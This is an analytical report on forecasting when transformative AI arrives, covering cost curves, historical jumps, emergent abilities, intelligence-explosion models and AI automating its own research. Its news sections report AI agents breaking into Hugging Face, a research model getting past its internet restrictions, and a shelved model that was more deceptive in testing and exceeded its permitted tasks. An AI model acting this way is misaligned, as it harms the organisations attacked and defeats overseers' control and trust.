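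AI has plausible counterparts to evolutionary transitions. One is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which was introduced in 2017 as a faster-to-train method for translating text. It processes the words of a passage in parallel, while earlier designs mostly processed them one by one. Engineers then used it to build systems that almost nobody had expected from a translation method. The comparison is still an analogy, because engineers choose which designs to keep and can borrow from any earlier system, while animals inherit their nervous systems from their parents.

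Applied to AI, this account would have forecasters watch for changes in design, such as new kinds of memory or new ways for agents to share information. But it offers little early warning. Chromosomes may have spread for reasons unrelated to what they later made possible, and the transformer's most obvious advantage in 2017 was speed. Someone watching for a transition then would have seen a useful efficiency improvement, like many others that led to no major change.

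## Using the record of engineered technologies

Engineers designed the transformer to solve a problem they already understood, and published it for anyone to copy. Eukaryotic cells did not originate that way, so ships, aeroplanes and power stations are probably better comparisons for AI than cells or ant colonies. Their builders also left far better records.

### What changes when people do the building

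Engineers can persist with a design that performs poorly at first because they have calculated that it will eventually outperform the alternatives, whereas natural selection keeps only what works now. Early jet engines burned fuel quickly and wore out fast, but their developers persisted because they knew that propellers lose efficiency near the speed of sound. Carter's model of hard steps assumes that each step has constant odds of happening, which doesn't suit engineering because people who want a step to happen can try more often and in better places.

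Engineers also copy across lineages, as AI developers did when they used the transformer for images and protein structures. Copying speeds up progress but leaves a forecaster with fewer independent cases. Two companies that reach the same result in the same month may have read the same paper, so their results may not be independent in the way that the many separate origins of eyes are.

People also fund technologies deliberately and record how much they spend. A forecaster can compare a technology's progress with its budgets, output and prices, which is impossible for the evolution of the first animals. But a trend that depends on spending can end when the spending stops.

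Builders can also stop, and a forecast may persuade them to. A company that expects its next model to be dangerous can delay it, which no one can do with an earthquake. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes a similar point about risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

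### Decisions that moved dates in 2026

In July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately paused some of the work in its research clusters. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected a new model soon but said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

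In September one of OpenAI's research models found a way past its internet restrictions, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those three weeks, an outsider trying to forecast OpenAI's next model could easily have assumed that training was still paused.

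OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it over safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. It also wrote better and handled complex jobs more independently, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. A forecaster could therefore have been right that OpenAI would have a more capable model by October but wrong that it would release it. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most seven weeks after the date planned for GPT-6.1 Astra.

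Anthropic then delayed a model, though no accident had prompted the delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company's next model would begin pretraining, the first stage of training, in January instead of November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, which Anthropic will extend if safety work goes too slowly.

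The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. This rule directly slows the feedback that could drive an intelligence explosion. If each generation takes 120 days to build and needs the previous model from the first day, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. That would lengthen the same cycle by 50 to 75%.

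Outsiders can't verify most of this. The techtrenches.dev post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. In August, some readers similarly suspected that OpenAI might be describing a training run that was going badly as a safety pause. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is some evidence that its delay is real, because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But a forecaster still has only the company's word for how long the delay was and why it happened.

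The delays are also small compared with changes in the pace of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expected that progress would "still seem fast" after a slowdown.

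One company's pause can delay the first arrival of a given ability only until its nearest rival reaches it. Suppose the leader would get there in March and the rival in May. A six-week pause by the leader would delay the first arrival by six weeks, but a six-month pause would delay it by only two months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long delay would need an agreement between them.

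In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they could monitor their models better. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), no companies had agreed to it. A limit that every leading developer observed could delay advances in AI by far more than any pause so far, and a trend line fitted to earlier years would not predict that delay.

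### Costs that fall with experience

Trends are most useful for quantities that depend on thousands of small decisions instead of one large one. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported, in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have since followed a similar pattern, which economists call Wright's law:

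c(x) = c₁ x^(−w)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number built so far and w measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a fall of 20% per doubling means w is about 0.32. After ten doublings, or 1,024 units, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the first unit's cost. The next 1,024 units lower it by only another 20%. Costs therefore keep falling at a steady yearly rate only if total output keeps doubling at regular intervals.

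*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than a version of Moore's law in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart because output usually grows exponentially. If output doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling of output is the same as a fall of about 11% a year.

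Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when people change their production plans. If a government pays for twice as many solar panels, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. A long pause in production should delay the fall in costs only under Wright's law. It is hard to tell from past data which law is right, because cheaper products sell more, so falling costs may partly cause the rise in output.

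Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, measured how far forecasts of this kind go wrong. For 53 technologies, they made forecasts using only the data available at earlier dates and then compared them with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus a random shock whose effect lasts. In the simplest version, where the shocks are independent, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

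K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from shocks that add up after the forecast. On its own, it would make the typical error grow with the square root of the horizon. The second comes from estimating the average rate on a limited record. Any mistake in that rate repeats every year, so over long horizons the error grows in proportion to time.

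Suppose a forecaster has 20 years of data, K is 0.15 (shocks of about 15%) and the cost falls by 10% a year. The typical error is a factor of about 1.5 after five years and about 2.6 after 20 years. The central forecast for year 20 is 12% of today's cost, and one typical error in either direction gives a range from 5% to 31%. The range is wide, but even at its upper end the cost falls by 69%.

Real shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes forecast errors larger. When Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this persistence and each technology's volatility, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore attach a tested margin of error to a new cost trend, but not to any of the growth curves fitted to world history. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) later developed a similar method for Wright's law and found that it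 worked reasonably well on 51 products and technologies.

Forecasters can use this method to estimate roughly what computing power will cost in 2036, but they can't use it to date transformative AI unless they know how much computing power that takes. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to imitate evolution spanned 13 orders of magnitude. If affordable computing power grew tenfold every four years, that range alone would spread the date over 52 years, so a more accurate cost trend would hardly narrow the forecast.

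### How often progress has jumped

Smooth trends sometimes break. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, searched history for cases, and Katja Grace (2020) reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

The researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate would cover the gap between the expected value and the new record. If the longest bridge span had grown by 5 metres a year and a new bridge's span was 500 metres above the trend, that would be a jump of 100 years. For an exponential trend, they compared ratios, so if a measure had doubled every 20 years and a new record was 32 times the expected value, the jump would be five doublings, or 100 years. The size of the jump therefore depends on which kind of curve the researcher thinks the earlier data followed, which can be hard to judge from only a few old records.

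They examined nearly 40 trends and found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than 100 years. The first two columns below come from their list, and the third comes from the histories of the projects.

| Event | Measure that jumped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of buildings | Low, flat-topped tombs |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | Nearly four years of construction |
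| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of messages across the Atlantic | Shorter undersea cables, and a failed attempt in 1857 |
| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | The same | The first cable, and a failed attempt in 1865 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | A secret German project |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic | A newspaper prize, on offer since 1913 |
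| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Four years of construction |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | The discovery of fission in 1938, then a secret project |
| First intercontinental missile, 1958 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Shorter-range rockets and test flights |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconductivity | The first superconductor of this family, in 1986 |

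Most of these jumps followed years of deliberate work. Londoners could watch the *Great Eastern* being built beside the Thames. The jump in superconductors came with less warning. The record temperature for superconductivity had stood at 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. A new family of materials raised it to about 35 degrees in 1986, and within about a year it was 93.

However, these signs are much easier to read in hindsight. The cable projects of 1857 and 1865 looked like the successful ones until the cables broke. Like the studies of past collapses, the list also leaves out cases in which the same signs led to nothing. Secrecy makes forecasting harder too. Physicists could infer in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, but very few people knew in 1944 how close one was.

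About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. Grace warns that this share is at best an upper limit for ordinary trends, because the team looked for trends that people suspected of containing large jumps. On average, each trend had about one large jump per thousand years. At that rate, a given trend has about a 2% chance of a large jump over 20 years, and someone who watches 100 trends should expect to see about two. Some of the trends go back thousands of years and include long periods when little happened, so the rate for a modern, well-funded field could be considerably higher.

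A jump in one measure may also have little effect on society. The *Great Eastern* was the largest ship in the world for about 40 years, but it lost money carrying passengers. Nuclear weapons increased explosive power per unit of weight by what would have been thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but the team found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A forecaster of transformative AI would have to choose a measure and explain why it matters.

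### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language models provide the closest modern parallel to these jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could hardly add three-digit numbers. The version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network) did clearly better, and the largest did better still.

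Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer takes 50 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Correct 50-step answers |
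|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

The model improves steadily at single steps, while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match with the right answer. Schaeffer's team also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them harshly enough.

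The reply explains many of the curves, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an employer who needs a working program gets little from one that is mostly correct. Small errors in estimating accuracy per step also cause large errors in the forecast. A forecaster who expects 0.98 accuracy per step predicts that 36% of 50-step answers will be right. If the true figure is 0.99, 61% will be right.

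Scoring does not explain every case either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scores that gave credit for small improvements.

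Whether a model learns an ability can also depend on chance in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained networks of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned the ability and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks got larger. So the odds of success can change smoothly even when the ability appears abruptly in any one series of models. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once sees just one of the possible outcomes.

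By 2025 the evidence supported neither the view that all sudden abilities are real nor the view that all are artefacts. Smooth progress on specific tasks was less common than the neatest curves suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier results and found that a simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases.

Developers of the largest models seem to be in a similar position in 2026. Pachocki reports the loss of several OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He thinks new abilities may appear when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know which ones. He also accepts that improvements after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing this measure. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the next model's loss and still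 have little idea what new abilities it will have.

### One technology with several dates

We can know what a technology can do without knowing when it will change the economy. In the 1980s, computers were widely used but seemed to have little effect on measured productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David, explains this by comparison with electricity, which took about 40 years to produce large productivity gains.

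Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a moving magnet could produce an electric current. Thomas Edison's power station on Pearl Street in New York began selling electricity in 1882. Yet by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and electric light had reached only about 3% of homes. It took roughly another 20 years for motors to supply half of factory power. Annual growth in manufacturing productivity was then about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade.

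Factory buildings were a major reason for the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The first factory owners to adopt electricity mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required a new building, and a factory with working steam engines was often worth keeping until it wore out. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design the new factories.

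David estimated that the growth of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s. Other causes could explain the rest, such as the assembly line, which itself benefited from electric motors. Electrification is also a single case, and AI might spread through firms more quickly because most of it needs no new factory. Still, the question "when will electricity transform industry?" had at least three defensible answers, depending on whether someone meant the first power station, the first widespread use of motors or the rise in productivity. An investor in 1882 could have predicted the price of electricity perfectly and still misjudged the date of the productivity rise by decades, because they did not know how long mill owners would keep their old buildings.

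## Deciding between one turning point and several

Electricity changed industry slowly because many factory owners waited for their old buildings to wear out. Unlike electric motors, AI systems could help design their successors. If they take over AI research, progress could speed up so much that one date matters more than all the others. Researchers who doubt this expect several large changes, perhaps many years apart, with no single moment at which transformative AI arrives.

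### The case for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design one better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

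Good was too confident when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress could slow down even if machines did all the research, because each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Whether an explosion would follow depends on how quickly research gets harder, which Good did not try to measure.

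Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the current version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips require new factories that take years to build.

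Chan and colleagues also estimate how many researchers AI could supply. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

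### How fast the loop would run

Researchers usually summarise how hard it is to find software improvements with one number, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

If r is 1, the researchers have to do as much work as everyone before them put together in order to double efficiency once more. In general, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But suppose AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who finish the work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes

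2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use. Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 65 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
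| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 days | 1.3 years |

If r is 0.7, AI keeps improving itself, but each improvement takes longer than the last and the explosion dies out. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, as in the curves Roodman fitted to world output. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits how efficient software can get. Nobody knows how many doublings would happen before then.

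Even at r = 1.9 the acceleration has no sharp beginning, because each doubling just takes less time than the last. Dating the explosion therefore requires choosing a threshold, such as ten times the present pace, and Chan and colleagues admit that it is "tricky" to define the event precisely.

### How well anyone knows r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the available evidence made such an explosion plausible. Later that year, two researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, produced new estimates and explained why they didn't trust them much.

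*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares the growth of software efficiency with the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the critical value of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

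Counting papers about language is a poor measure of research effort because it leaves out relevant work in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its number of staff. In logarithmic terms, computing power grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, while software efficiency in the field grew by 1.1. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew by about 1.15, and dividing efficiency growth by this figure gives an r of about 0.96. This measure ignores everything OpenAI learned from people outside the company.

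How researchers account for computing power matters even more than which data they use. Testing ideas requires chips, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen with roughly the chips that already exist. In a standard economic formula that gives chips the same two-thirds weight, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises effective effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). Ho and Whitfill say that this divides every estimate of r by three. The central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

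A stricter formula treats computing power as an absolute limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a version in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. A bottleneck like this rules out infinite growth, but a year's worth of progress can still take only 12 days, which most people would call an explosion.

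Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but that it might if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

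The value of r may also be higher than these estimates, most of which leave out improvements made after the first stage of training. They also treat an increase in the quality of AI as an increase in its quantity, although one brilliant researcher may find things that a thousand mediocre ones never would.

Chan and colleagues put the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields into their own model and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months of full automation. These averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, which is odd because the same paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled their output and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold speed would take about 23 months. This adjustment changes the result much less than the treatment of computing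 power does.

So r could well be above 1, but nobody has shown that it is. Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of existing data will add little. They propose experiments instead, such as giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

### How much AI research AI was doing by late 2026

An explosion of this kind also requires AI that can do the research, and the evidence on whether AI can do so has changed quickly. Most of the figures in the table come from AI companies, as reported by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues.

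| What changed | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude did with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic's own models rated the work |
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding by AI | Grew 100-fold in six months | Shows what OpenAI spent, not what it gained |
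| Choice of the next research step | Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice in 64% of cases, up from 50% for 2025 models | One test, by the model's developer |
| Workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey, about 4 times at Anthropic | Self-reports are often too high |

AI systems also have clear weaknesses. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Models do best on tasks where they can check an answer quickly, such as making a given program run faster.

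All these figures describe what goes into research. The pace of research has changed less. Anthropic reported in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR's November 2026 estimate of a doubled pace may mean this has begun to change, but it covers only well-specified tasks, at which AI is best. Anthropic had also hired more people and bought more chips, so the estimate doesn't show that AI caused the doubling.

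Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, meaning that AI progress would accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when a 4.5-point gain also doubles the effective amount of research, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

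They then compared this threshold with experience. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers thought AI had made them about four times as productive by the later part of this period, which is a gain of 9% per point. At the threshold of 15% per point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even fourfold too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

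That is probably right for the period as a whole, but the margin is smaller than it looks. If r is 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 8% per point, and the engineers' estimate would exceed it. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first 8 points brought no gain and the last 8 brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining loop soon.

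Forecasts of the intelligence explosion are sensitive to this uncertainty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a date for an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all of it. By August 2026 the group's dates had moved slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists its November update under the title *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Because changing one assumption can move a forecast date by years, the date is better evidence of what the forecasters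 assume than of when the event will happen.

### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology". According to the summary of their view in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AGI might have profound effects, but these would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

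On this view, AGI isn't a milestone like the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and it changed world politics almost at once, whereas people could dispute whether AGI had arrived, and its effects would take longer. A company might announce that its new model meets some definition of AGI, but an employer would still have to find out whether the model could do a particular job, train people to work with it and change how the firm was organised.

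A definition based on economic effects doesn't help, because nobody can tell whether AI meets it until AI has spread through the economy. Tests of behaviour are easier to run, but a model can pass a medical exam and still be of little use in a hospital. AI's achievements also depend on what people allow it to do. An AI system can't outperform medical researchers at their whole job unless someone lets it run trials on patients, and most people would refuse, however capable it was.

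This is a good argument against putting one date on AGI, but a weaker one against putting one date on automated AI research. A company that has automated its research doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt anything, and the result would matter to a government even if no other firm had changed how it worked. People who see AI as a normal technology can accept this. They could say that self-improvement needs its own warning system and that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for.

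The policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion from the uneven abilities of AI, which can be superhuman at one task and poor at another that people find easy. If AI had improved evenly, it would have met the various definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. Toner compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single object from a distance, and argues that AI was inside it by 2026.

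She recommends naming the specific change that would matter and saying why. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an explosion; AI that adapts as well as people do, which could cause permanent job losses; and AI that no longer needs people because it can supply its own energy and chips. These could arrive in the same year or decades apart. For example, self-sufficient AI would need many robots, while automated research might need none.

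### Which transformation comes first

If there are several changes, their order may matter as much as their dates. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible paths:

- **Silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an explosion, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's.
- **Turbocharged economy.** AI first speeds up many industries and sciences. Some people get extremely rich, many lose their jobs, and the explosion begins later, in a society that has already learned to live with AI agents.
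- **Epistemics first.** AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, which could leave them either much better or much worse prepared for what follows.

Only the first path comes close to a single turning point. Forethought considers two reasons to focus on it anyway. AI might advance so fast that nothing else has time to change society first. The few people who worry about AI now might also have unusual influence if everyone else had ignored it.

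Forethought finds the arguments for a single turning point not very convincing, because present systems already seem close to being able to cause large changes and technologies seldom improve in sudden jumps. AI Impacts' record of past technologies supports the point about jumps. But the ships, bridges and telegraph cables in that record couldn't improve themselves, so they are weak evidence about a technology that might.

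The falling cost of running AI provides a better argument. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford now, even if models never became more capable than today's best. The researchers call this "cognitive industrialization", and it could transform a good deal of office work whether or not an explosion follows.

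This argument may also fail for contests, such as an attack on a computer network and the defence against it. The most capable model may be the only one that matters there, and both sides would then spend their savings on a better one. The argument seems sound for routine work. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes may be a more accurate picture than a single step caused by AGI. They don't dismiss the explosion, but they expect real systems to slow down well before growth becomes infinite.

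### Why speeding up most of the work is not enough

Much of the disagreement depends on arithmetic that computer engineers have used for decades. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and doesn't speed up the other 20%. The project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would be only five times faster.

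Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's position depends on the remaining 20% being common and hard to automate, and there is some evidence for this in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding takes a little over a third of the time behind each release, making it 2.8 times as fast would increase releases by about 30%. The rest of the time might go to deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing what breaks. Users' limited attention also limits downloads.

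The gap is even wider across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Yet the same arithmetic can also support a sudden change. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times faster.

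| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first 80% of the work makes it less than five times as fast, while automating the last 1% doubles the speed. Bottlenecks will keep AI's effect small if part of the remaining work needs a human being, a slow experiment or a signature, but not if AI later learns to do all of it. Someone who had seen only the first 80% automated could easily conclude that the bottlenecks were permanent in either case.

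Cunningham and colleagues describe a further possibility, in which AI greatly improves some parts of its own design but not others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them free only halves the cost. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. The result would be a growth spurt that stops, but a forecaster who saw only the first few months could not distinguish it from the start of an explosion.

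### What each side can say to the other

Supporters of one turning point can reply that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research doesn't depend on diffusion through the economy. A company can use its own model as soon as it is built, even if hospitals may take ten years to adopt it. AI research is almost entirely digital, its results are often easy to check, and the companies doing it know their own work better than any other industry's. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. A far more capable system might appear while people were still debating whether AI had raised productivity.

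Some effects of AI don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which did not require the company to adopt them. A superintelligent system that acted through computer networks, or helped one state gain a decisive military lead, could change the world before most firms had found a use for it.

Defenders of several turning points have an equally good reply, which is that AI companies have bottlenecks too. Training runs can take three months or more, and AI researchers who think a hundred times faster would still have to wait for them to finish. Even at the present rate of progress, internet text for training is on course to run short by about 2028. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but checking an answer in biology usually requires growing cells.

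The loop may also depend on diffusion. More chips cost money, which must come from customers or from investors who expect customers. If hospitals, banks and factories adopt AI slowly, sales grow slowly, and eventually the companies can't pay for larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include this link in their fullest model. It is weak for now because investors supply much of the money in advance, but public opposition could strengthen it. They cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

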